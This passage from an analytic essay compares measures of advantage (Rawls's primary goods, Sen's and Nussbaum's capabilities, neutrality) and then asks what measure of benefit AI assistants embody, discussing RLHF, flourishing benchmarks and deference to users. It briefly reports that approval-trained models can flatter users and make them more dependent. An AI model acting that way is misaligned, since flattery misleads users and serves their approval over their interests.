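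Nelson's objection is strong against anyone who defends capabilities on the grounds that everybody has reason to want them. But Rawls had long since replaced that kind of argument with one about what citizens need, and Nussbaum had come to rely mainly on human dignity. It is also doubtful whether Sen accepts the requirement of neutrality. When he wrote that "the important feature of 'neutrality'" would be lost if every list of primary goods served some people's ends very well and other people's hardly at all, he was describing what Rawls's theory needs. He later left open whether theories of justice should be neutral. The objection therefore rules out one neutral justification, universal usefulness, but does not show that there are no others.

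Lehning had reached the opposite conclusion about Sen in 1990. For him, a neutral state gives everyone a reasonable opportunity to pursue any permissible conception of the good. A disability can reduce a person's opportunity to do this without reducing their primary goods. Sen's measure captures this loss, so Lehning concludes that it serves neutrality better than Rawls's. He admits that Sen never places capabilities in the debate about neutrality.

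Lehning and Nelson can both be largely right, because they ask different questions. Sen distinguishes differences in people's ends from differences in what people can do with their resources. A Catholic who can walk and a Catholic who uses a wheelchair may have the same ends, and Sen's measure is fairer to the wheelchair user than an index of income would be. This does not show whether the measure is fair between Catholics and atheists, which is the kind of neutrality Nelson's article addresses.

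Lehning answers Arneson's suspicion of perfectionism by arguing that an objective measure need not be perfectionist, since otherwise Rawls's index would be perfectionist too. He adds that Sen lets each person judge their own standard of living. This second point does not help much, because an official who compares the monk with the worker needs a standard that applies to both.

### Two attempts to combine capabilities with neutrality

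Lowry accepts the usual reasons for neutrality but thinks they sometimes count against it. One main reason is to stop the state from putting vulnerable groups at a disadvantage. Disabled people are often such a group, and a measure based on primary goods overlooks much of what they lack. Lowry would therefore use capabilities, which he thinks requires a public ranking of opportunities in social and cultural life. The list of opportunities should be long, because if it leaves out swimming, officials will not count a wheelchair user's inability to get into the local pool as a disadvantage.

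Lowry is unconvinced that a neutralist could draw up this ranking by asking how common each activity is. The approach would fit some cases. Most people never eat at Charlie Trotter's, an expensive restaurant, and do not feel excluded. If McDonald's barred a small group while serving millions of their fellow citizens, members of that group could reasonably feel that they were not being treated as equals. But traffic jams are common too, and nobody is excluded by missing them. Lowry adds that people also need to belong to smaller groups, such as the deaf community, whose activities may be rare in society as a whole.

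He concludes that the public has to debate which activities are valuable, and he calls this position "public value perfectionism". It is a modest form of perfectionism, since its purpose is to give disabled people a fair share of opportunities rather than to steer anyone towards a better life.

Lowry may concede more to perfectionism than he needs to. He suspects that activities matter for inclusion because people widely believe they contribute to well-being or have some other meaning. An official can act on such beliefs without sharing them. For example, she can fund a signing theatre because deaf people tell her it is central to their community, without deciding whether theatre improves a life. But if she can afford only the theatre or an accessible pool, she cannot work out which loss would be greater just from knowing that each group values its own activity.

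Brooks proposes replacing Rawls's primary goods with Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Because the list names particular capabilities and sets a minimum for each, Brooks thinks it avoids Rawls's complaint that capabilities are too hard to measure. He also argues that Rawls cannot reject capabilities just because they involve an account of what is good, since primary goods do too. Rawls would have to show that some reasonable doctrine is incompatible with capabilities.

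Brooks finds doctrines that are incompatible with parts of Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Reproductive choice, which she includes under bodily integrity, would conflict with Roman Catholicism, and the Puritans did not regard leisure as a good. He concludes that the list cannot be the object of the overlapping consensus Nussbaum hopes for, but that it can still replace the primary goods.

This change of place does not seem to help. Rawls wanted primary goods, too, to be acceptable to people of every reasonable doctrine, so a Catholic who rejects reproductive choice has the same reason to reject it in either place. Brooks's suggestion that Nussbaum could describe her capabilities in less detail is more promising. Catholics could presumably then accept "bodily integrity", but officials could not tell from the list whether a woman who is unable to get an abortion lacks that capability.

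### Is there a consensus on the list?

An overlapping consensus on Nussbaum's ten capabilities would give a government a neutral justification for using the list. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, looks for evidence of such a consensus. Rawls expected to find an overlapping consensus in democratic societies, whose citizens already share institutions, but Nussbaum wants hers to hold throughout the world. Many states have no democratic structures or free press.

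International law offers some evidence of agreement. More than 160 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that protects individual liberties and democratic rights and forbids discrimination. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and Katzer thinks a considerable number of these states support the treaties they sign only in words. He notes that Nussbaum herself sees worldwide acceptance of liberal institutions as a hope for the future.

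The consensus might instead be hypothetical, the agreement people would reach if they could reflect without intimidation. Nussbaum asks them to begin with the idea of human dignity. Katzer observes that the modern idea of dignity already implies that all human beings have equal status, which many people in the past would have rejected. As an example of how people have justified inequality, Katzer cites Menenius Agrippa's parable, recounted by the Roman historian Livy, which compares society to a body in which every part has its proper place.

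So a worldwide consensus is mostly Nussbaum's hope, and its hypothetical form includes only people who already believe in equality. This weakens her claim to universal agreement, but it also gives her a reply to the argument against neutrality. Katzer concludes that the liberal items on the list, such as political participation and freedom of conscience, rest on a moral standpoint of equality more than on what is good for people. If he is right, the vote can count as an advantage without anyone showing that voters live better than non-voters. The reply is harder to extend to play or contact with nature, since a government could treat its citizens as equals and provide neither.

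Johnson thinks that if Nussbaum wants to respect people who reject parts of her list, she must either cut it down to what all reasonable people can accept or apply the full list only to those who accept it. He recommends that she adopt an openly comprehensive liberalism instead, which would let her keep the whole list and apply it to everyone.

### Is neutrality worth having?

A perfectionist can accept without regret that no measure is neutral. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that there are many valuable ways of life and nobody can combine them all. In a passage that Lehning quotes, he says that political action should help people to pursue valid conceptions of the good "and to discourage evil or empty ones". Raz also thinks that autonomy is valuable only if people use it for worthwhile projects. On his view, it would be reasonable to leave worthless options out of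 a person's capability set, so a tenth casino nearby would not make a gambler better off. Arneson takes a smaller step in this direction when he allows governments to push people into healthy habits.

Raz denies that a perfectionist government must impose its own way of life on everyone, because it can recognise the value of ways of life that people in power do not follow. He thinks that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of a culture.

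Lehning replies that the powerful would still decide which conceptions of the good are valid, and might well favour their own. He bases neutrality on equal respect, which we owe to people because they can work out their own conception of the good. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that perfectionism could harm minorities even if officials meant well. As Lowry reports the argument, a minority that wanted public support for its practices would have to defend them in the majority's terms, and might fail to convey why they matter. If it lost the debate, its members would pay taxes to subsidise other people's activities, and their own would become more expensive by comparison.

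A perfectionist measure could also be insulting. Suppose a town closes a bingo hall and a concert hall, but compensates only the concertgoers because officials consider bingo an empty pastime. The town is telling the bingo players that the loss of something they enjoyed does not count. They can object to this without claiming that bingo is as valuable as concerts.

This answer depends on the moral premise of equal respect, which some people reject. Nagel was right that neutrality needs as much justification as any other position. But Raz also cares about people's freedom to shape their own lives, so he cannot dismiss the bingo players' complaint as easily as someone who thinks a few people are born to rule.

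### What a more modest measure gives up

Someone who wants to stay neutral could measure less, for example by setting a low threshold that counts people as badly off only if they lack things like food, shelter and safety from violence. This avoids most disputes about the good life, because people of nearly every doctrine regard starvation as an evil. Some disputes would remain, such as those with parents who refuse medicine for their children on religious grounds.

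However, a low threshold leaves most people uncompared with one another. If 50 people in a town of 1,000 fall below it, officials can rank each of them below each of the other 950. That settles 47,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs, slightly under 10%. These may well be the most urgent comparisons, but the threshold misses some serious complaints altogether. Katzer notes that people survive under many dictatorships that severely restrict their rights. Someone who measured only survival could not say that a well-fed woman who lacked the vote was at any disadvantage.

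The other way is to accept a partial ordering, as Sen does, and rank one person above another only when the ranking does not depend on disputed weights. The measure then leaves the monk and the worker unranked, so nobody has to contradict either of them. The less people agree on the weights, the more comparisons the measure leaves unsettled. The table uses three people, with scores out of 10 for health and education respectively: Dev (8 and 3), Eva (5 and 4), and Finn (4 and 7).

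| Method | What people must agree on, besides the two capabilities | Pairs ranked, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, with health at 40% | The weight of each capability | 3 |
| A range of weights, with health between 40% and 60% | Which weights are unreasonable | 2 |
| Dominance | Nothing further | 0 |
| A threshold of 4 for each capability | The minimum level | 2 |
| A threshold of 2 for each capability | The minimum level | 0 |

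The threshold of 4 and the range of weights each rank two pairs of people, but the threshold puts Dev last and the range of weights puts Eva last. So officials who want to avoid exact weights still have to choose between methods, and Dev and Eva have opposite interests in that choice.

Dominance requires the least agreement about weights, but people must still agree on which capabilities to include. A longer list would leave out fewer ways of life, and Lowry is right that it would also reveal more kinds of disadvantage. But with each added capability, someone who is behind on all the others might be ahead on that one, and dominance then couldn't rank the two people. If scores on different capabilities were unrelated and nobody tied, the chance that one of two people would be ahead on all *n* of them would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 50% for two capabilities, 25% for three and about 0.2% for ten.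 In practice, disadvantages tend to occur together (poor people are often also ill and badly housed), so dominance would rank more pairs than this. But if the list included everything that anyone values, it would still rank hardly any.

Officials sometimes have to choose between people whom a measure leaves unranked. Suppose a council can pay for Dev's evening classes or Finn's medical treatment, but not both, and neither man counts as worse off than the other. The council could hold a vote or toss a coin, and the coin toss would favour nobody's way of life. If Finn loses the toss, the council can tell him that he had a fair chance, but not that Dev needed the money more.

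## What an AI meant to benefit everyone could measure

The people who build AI systems make choices for millions of users that are comparable to a council's choice between one man's evening classes and another man's medical treatment. The council knows it is choosing, but the people building AI often don't ask whose advantage they are comparing or how.

### Where a measure enters

Developers train chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to give more answers of the kind they preferred. This makes approval the measure of benefit, much as satisfaction is for a utilitarian. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

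Values also enter when developers choose the text a model learns from. Laukkonen and colleagues want them to include more text from a range of ethical traditions, so that models do not simply absorb "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco". Developers then test the finished model, and to test how much it benefits people, they need a view of what benefits people.

Someone must also decide what an assistant does when a user has stated no preference. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city and says nothing else. An assistant that compares only the salaries treats income as the default measure, while one that asks about her friends treats friendship as relevant too. Finally, a company or a government decides who gets access to the assistant, at what price and in which languages.

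A badly chosen measure can do serious unintended harm. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, discuss a widely used algorithm for predicting patients' health risks. Its designers used spending on health care as a stand-in for need, and so in effect assumed that everyone who falls ill can get treatment equally easily. But people spend little on care they cannot get, and the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients.

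### What the promises imply

Some statements of purpose promise benefit in broad terms. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence" and aim to "empower as many people as possible". The second phrase also appears in documents from the Partnership on AI and a European Commission expert group.

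"As many people as possible" suggests a headcount, which requires a test for whether a person counts as empowered. Suppose one product lets a million people start a song by voice, and another lets a thousand blind people read their post. A headcount ranks the first higher. Anyone who finds this absurd is already weighing what the products allow people to do. London and Heidari observe that such documents do not always make clear who should gain power or how.

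Companies' own guidelines for their models describe the model's character in more detail. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe two of them. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when the company, developers and users disagree, and a December 2025 update added the directives "love humanity, be curious, be warm". In the constitution for its Claude models, issued in January 2026, Anthropic asks for helpfulness and ethical reasoning alongside safety. Laukkonen and colleagues consider it an open question which dimensions of well-being a model should support and how to balance conflicting conceptions of the good life.

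On this description, neither document implies a particular measure of advantage. Yet a company that has to decide which of two models is better for users it will never meet needs some way to compare what happens to them. A warm and honest friend can give good advice without such a measure, but she advises only a few people she knows well.

### Equal shares

One option is to measure shares of resources, such as income, computing power or access to AI. Suppose a government gave every adult 100 hours a month with a good AI assistant. An official who counted these hours as the benefit would need to assume only that access is useful for most plans of life and that people who do not want it can leave it unused. She would not have to judge how anyone used the hours, and she could check them in a log.

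Sen's objection to Rawls applies here too. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of questions well in English but only 60% in a language with few written texts. If every question takes the same time, 100 hours with the assistant give an English speaker 95 useful hours and a speaker of the other language 60. Ratti and Graves make the same point about bicycles, which greatly extend what people can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but not in a desert. A resourcist such as Pogge could reply that we should count good access in one's own language as the resource. That correction is sensible, but officials would know to make it only after finding out what people can do with the assistant.

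Most people have little direct use for a share of computing power, so its value to them would depend mainly on what they could exchange it for. A share of the income from AI would avoid the language problem, but it would reopen the dispute between Rawls and Van Parijs over whether someone who surfs all day instead of working is entitled to public support.

### A floor of capabilities and a plan of one's own

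London and Heidari ask how an AI system changes the lives a person could lead. They start with Sen's formula for a capability set, *Q*, and add the conditions of the person's society, such as its roads and social norms. They then pick out the lives that keep her at or above a minimum level of every basic capability, following Nussbaum's list. If *r*(*b*) gives the levels of these capabilities in a life *b*, and *θ* gives the minimum levels, the acceptable lives are

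{*b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ*}.

An AI system wrongs a person if it leaves her with no life in this set. It also wrongs her if it takes away a life that she ranks among the best open to her and leaves nothing at least as good. A life is among the best if no other dominates it by her own goals, so someone who values both her career and her family does not need to say how many evenings at home a promotion is worth.

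London and Heidari also separate weak benefits from meaningful ones. For most people, a voice-controlled speaker that saves them from reaching for their phones is a weak benefit. A benefit is meaningful if it improves someone's basic capabilities or advances her own plan of life. For example, an assistant that plans meals and shopping could help an older woman with early cognitive decline stay independent. London and Heidari would count eight new styles of house as a weak benefit to someone who does not care about style, whereas Heitzig and Potham would count them as attainable goals whether or not she wanted them. But London and Heidari's approach requires knowing much more about what each person values.

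Once someone is above all the minimums, her own values become the main measure of benefit. This leaves more room for different conceptions of the good than a public score for the whole of life would. But anyone who adopts this approach must accept the list of basic capabilities and the claim that everyone has an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of life. A nun who wants to take a vow she can never break might deny that she has an interest in being able to revise her plan.

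The minimum levels are also open to dispute. London and Heidari let them vary with a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of control over her environment. Nussbaum resists this kind of exception. A lower minimum may be realistic, but it could excuse a designer from fixing an obstacle that better technology could remove.

The approach works best for one person at a time. Suppose two applicants each regard the same job as the only one that fits their plans, and an AI system recommends one to the employer. Read literally, London and Heidari's ban on taking away someone's best available life seems to rule out recommending either applicant. They have no formula for choosing between the two. They offer the model as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and they do not intend anyone to automate their criteria.

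Ratti and Graves apply Nussbaum's list more practically, in companies' audits of their own systems. Auditors ask which capability a system is supposed to expand and what people must already have to benefit from it. For example, a company might use medical records to choose which diabetic patients receive healthy meals. If its developers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, they may send food that homeless patients cannot use. If they leave out scanned paper records because these take more work to process, they may overlook patients from poorer areas.

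In such an audit, the developers first document how they built the system. Software then flags passages relevant to these assumptions, ethicists or social scientists interpret them, and the auditors and developers discuss how to change the design. Nearly everyone can agree that diabetic patients should be healthier, so at first the audit requires little theory of the good life. The audit becomes more contentious when Ratti and Graves define the capability for health as the opportunity to take personal responsibility for one's health. A patient who would rather her family made these decisions might want the meals but not the responsibility.

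The United Nations has used capabilities to guide AI policy in poorer countries. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, describes a 2019 roadmap that judges AI by existing development goals and human rights. The roadmap lists infrastructure, data, human capabilities, and laws and policies as the four areas where countries need to build capacity. It can help a minister decide whether to pay for cables or teachers, but an assistant can't use it to determine which of two users is worse off.

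### Scoring flourishing

Measures of flourishing concern how well people's lives go, not just what people are free to do. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm, just as doctors promote health and prevent disease. They sort theories of flourishing into four families, based on pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, lists of objective goods, and virtue.

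Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between these four theories because they can support one another. Virtue can help people reach worthwhile goals and find satisfaction. But the theories can also conflict. Rawls's man who counts blades of grass does well by his pleasures and desires but poorly by most lists of objective goods. If he asks an AI assistant how to spend his retirement, the assistant has to give one of these standards more weight. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that there is no "view from nowhere", and want users and communities to decide what their systems should aim at.

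Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, had to be more definite because they wanted to score models. Their Flourishing AI Benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions of life. Six come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose five as things that almost everyone wants for their own sake, and included the sixth, financial stability, because it supports the others. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a component of it.

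More than three-quarters of the questions have a set answer. For the others, language models act as expert judges. A judge may also score an answer to a question about another part of life, so advice to discuss retirement savings with one's family can count towards relationships. Each dimension therefore has three scores: *O* for questions with set answers, *S* for open questions about that dimension, and *T* for relevant answers to other questions. The score for the dimension is their geometric mean,

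(*O* × *S* × *T*)^(1/3),

and the overall score is the geometric mean of all seven dimensions. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models tested in 2025, scored 74, 43 and 25 on the three parts of Faith, which gives 43.

| Dimension | Average of 28 models | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 81 | 88 |
| Health | 72 | 83 |
| Relationships | 67 | 79 |
| Happiness | 65 | 68 |
| Character | 58 | 87 |
| Meaning | 56 | 66 |
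| Faith | 35 | 43 |
| Overall | 60 | 72 |

If Faith had been left out, o3 would have scored about 78 overall. Because a geometric mean penalises low scores, ten more points in Faith would have raised its overall score by about two points, compared with about one for ten more in Finances. A developer who wanted a better score therefore had more reason to work on Faith, although nobody had argued that faith matters twice as much as money.

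The scoring can also penalise reluctance to take sides. An answer gets the minimum score if the judge finds it useless because it defers or does not address the question. An assistant that will not advise people on how to live could therefore lose points even if it had good reasons.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) compared the general test with a Christian version. Both versions had the same 807 questions, after a revision, and combined the scores the same way. But the judges for the Christian version applied Christian standards, on which people hold their health and money in trust for the service of God and others. Across 20 models, scores were about 17 points lower on the Christian version, and 31 points lower for Faith.

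Gloo, the company behind the tests, makes data and AI tools for faith-based and mission-driven organisations, according to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026). It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary models serve Christians poorly. The comparison still shows how much a score for benefit can depend on the conception of the good behind it.

Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models follow a "Procedural Secularism" rather than being neutral. The models avoid religious claims, put individual autonomy and subjective well-being first, and use the language of therapy or consensus. Avoiding religious claims is compatible with neutrality, since an adviser who did so would probably score poorly by Muslim or Buddhist standards too. Putting autonomy first is harder to defend as neutral. Researchers could learn more by scoring the same answers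 against the standards of several traditions. Scores that fell much further for Christianity than for Buddhism would be better evidence of bias than one low score.

In June 2026, Gloo tested 36 models on the Christian version. None scored above 78, and their scores on Faith averaged 50. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) found that models were still scoring lower on the Christian version.

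*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is more modest, acknowledging that "no single, definitive taxonomy of human outcomes is attainable". In its tests, a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, and a judge checks for particular helpful or harmful behaviour. This is more realistic than asking a single question, but like Gloo's tests it grades what a model writes, not how anyone's life goes afterwards. Laukkonen and colleagues want long-term studies of whether assistants help people grow or make them dependent.

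### Do Rawls's reasons apply to an assistant?

Rawls wanted a measure that people of different doctrines could all accept, because they live under institutions that can coerce them and are hard to leave. But nobody has to use a chat assistant. A church can offer a Christian assistant just as it can publish a Christian newspaper, and an atheist who dislikes the advice can go elsewhere. It would seem enough for the church to be honest about the assistant's values.

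This argument is good for a product with many rivals, but it weakens as a system becomes harder to avoid. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use AI systems directly each month, and more than two billion use Google's AI search summaries. If a few assistants with similar defaults advise most people on work and marriage, even someone who never uses one will live among people whose expectations the assistants have helped form. Schwartz's socialist had a similar complaint about a society devoted to getting more.

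People also cannot decline the software an employer uses to sort applications. Rawls's reasons apply directly where a state imposes values on AI. Laukkonen and colleagues give the example of China, which legally requires generative AI to align with the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

Rawls's argument for primary goods is harder to apply to an AI, because it starts from the political culture of democracies. An assistant used around the world has no single political culture to start from, and Laukkonen and colleagues concede that some cultures explicitly reject even individual agency and free thinking. The assistant's developer may want a common measure for the same reason Rawls did, but cannot justify it as he did.

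Laukkonen and colleagues want many organisations to build and adapt models, so that communities can choose systems that suit their values. Adults could then more easily leave a system they disliked. This would help a girl less if village elders chose the only assistant she could use and set it to say that secondary school is for boys. To prevent this, a developer would have to set some minimum standard that communities could not change, and say what it contained.

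Developers could also consult the public. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited a representative group of 1,000 people to draft principles for an Anthropic model. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the model was less biased and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec, but rejected some proposals as too risky, including one for custom political content. These consultations resemble Sen's public reasoning, except that the company decides which conclusions to adopt.

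### Deferring to each user

A developer might try to avoid the problem by using no measure of advantage and having the assistant help each user with whatever they ask for. This works well for many single requests. If a monk wants a psalm translated and a worker wants to compare two mortgages, the assistant can help both without judging the value of prayer or of owning a home.

It works less well when people ask for advice on relationships or difficult decisions. Ashton Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that what users want to hear often differs from what serves them best. They report that people readily take advice from AI but their well-being doesn't improve, and that flattering models make people more dependent. They propose an optional mode that developers would train for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Letting users choose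 an adviser that might disagree with them would make the advice less paternalistic, but the developer would still have to decide what counts as well-being, over what period, and whose interests to include.

Deferring to users doesn't settle what an AI should do when they want incompatible things. Suppose two patients ask a clinic's AI assistant for the last appointment. Giving it to whoever asked first avoids comparing their needs, but favours people who are free to keep checking their phones.

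It also gives no answer when a system affects people who do not use it. London and Heidari mention an older woman whose children install a surveillance device in her home, and a job seeker who may not know about the automated filter that might reject their application. Neither has given the system any instructions to follow.

Adaptive preferences are another difficulty. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh had not thought of themselves as malnourished, so they would have had no reason to ask an assistant about malnutrition. Suppose one of them asked only how to feel less tired at work. London and Heidari would let an adviser override a competent adult only under four conditions:

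- The adviser knows what she would choose by her own considered values.
- She is missing a fact that would change her choice.
- There is no way to tell her in time.
- The interference does not cost her more than the mistake would.

Their example is someone who pulls a distracted friend off the wrong train. An assistant in conversation can nearly always tell people what they are missing, so it would rarely have grounds to override them. It could tell the tired woman that she might be anaemic, suggest a test, and leave the decision to her.

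It is harder to decide what an assistant should mention when nobody has asked. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, might ask how to feed her children on her wage. She knew the men earned more, but she might not know of organisations that help women get better pay. An assistant that only helped her budget would be following her instructions. Anyone who thinks it should also mention these organisations is relying on a view of what she lacks. London and Heidari's conditions do not supply this view, because they start from her own considered values, which injustice may also have shaped.

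### The monk and the worker ask about money

Suppose the monk and the salaried worker, with 20,000 a year each, ask the same assistant what to do with their money. After paying for food and lodging and giving his father 4,000, the worker could save 3,000 a year and have a 30,000 deposit on a house in ten years. The monastery feeds and houses the monk, who is about to sign over his income to a charity permanently. The assistant's advice would depend on how it measured benefit, roughly as follows.

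| Measure | Advice to the monk | Advice to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the reply | Your generosity is admirable. | You will have your house before you know it. |
| Money held | Keep the income and invest it. | Save as much as you can. |
| Rawls's primary goods | Give away this year's money, but keep your claim to next year's. | If your share is fair, fit your plans to it. |
| Basic capabilities, then the person's own plan | Make sure you would have food and care if you left, then sign. | Make sure your tenancy is secure, then save for the house. |
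| General flourishing | Consider your security as well as your faith. | Consider your health and friendships as well as the house. |
| Christian flourishing | Use the money to serve God and others. | Ask how the house would help you to serve others. |
| Deference to the user | Here is a draft of the agreement. | Here is a savings plan. |

Under most of these measures, the assistant should help the worker save, but the measures differ much more on what it should do for the monk. If the assistant does not know who is asking, advice to save and invest will suit most people, but the monk will have to explain himself before he gets useful advice. The assistant could avoid much of this problem by asking what the money is for.

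After the monk answers, the assistant must still decide whether to warn him. An assistant that deferred to him would just draft the agreement. One that judged his advantage by primary goods or basic capabilities would first point out that he might need the income if he ever left the monastery. He may find the warning unnecessary, but he can still sign after reading it.

Suppose the worker asks how to get his house sooner. If he stops supporting his father, he can save 7,000 a year and have the deposit in a little over four years. An assistant that measured only the worker's money would recommend this, but one that counted basic capabilities for everyone affected would ask how his father would pay for food and lodging. Perhaps a sister can take over the payments. If nobody can, the advice must consider the father's needs as well as the worker's plans, and the worker's preferences alone cannot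 determine how much those needs should count.
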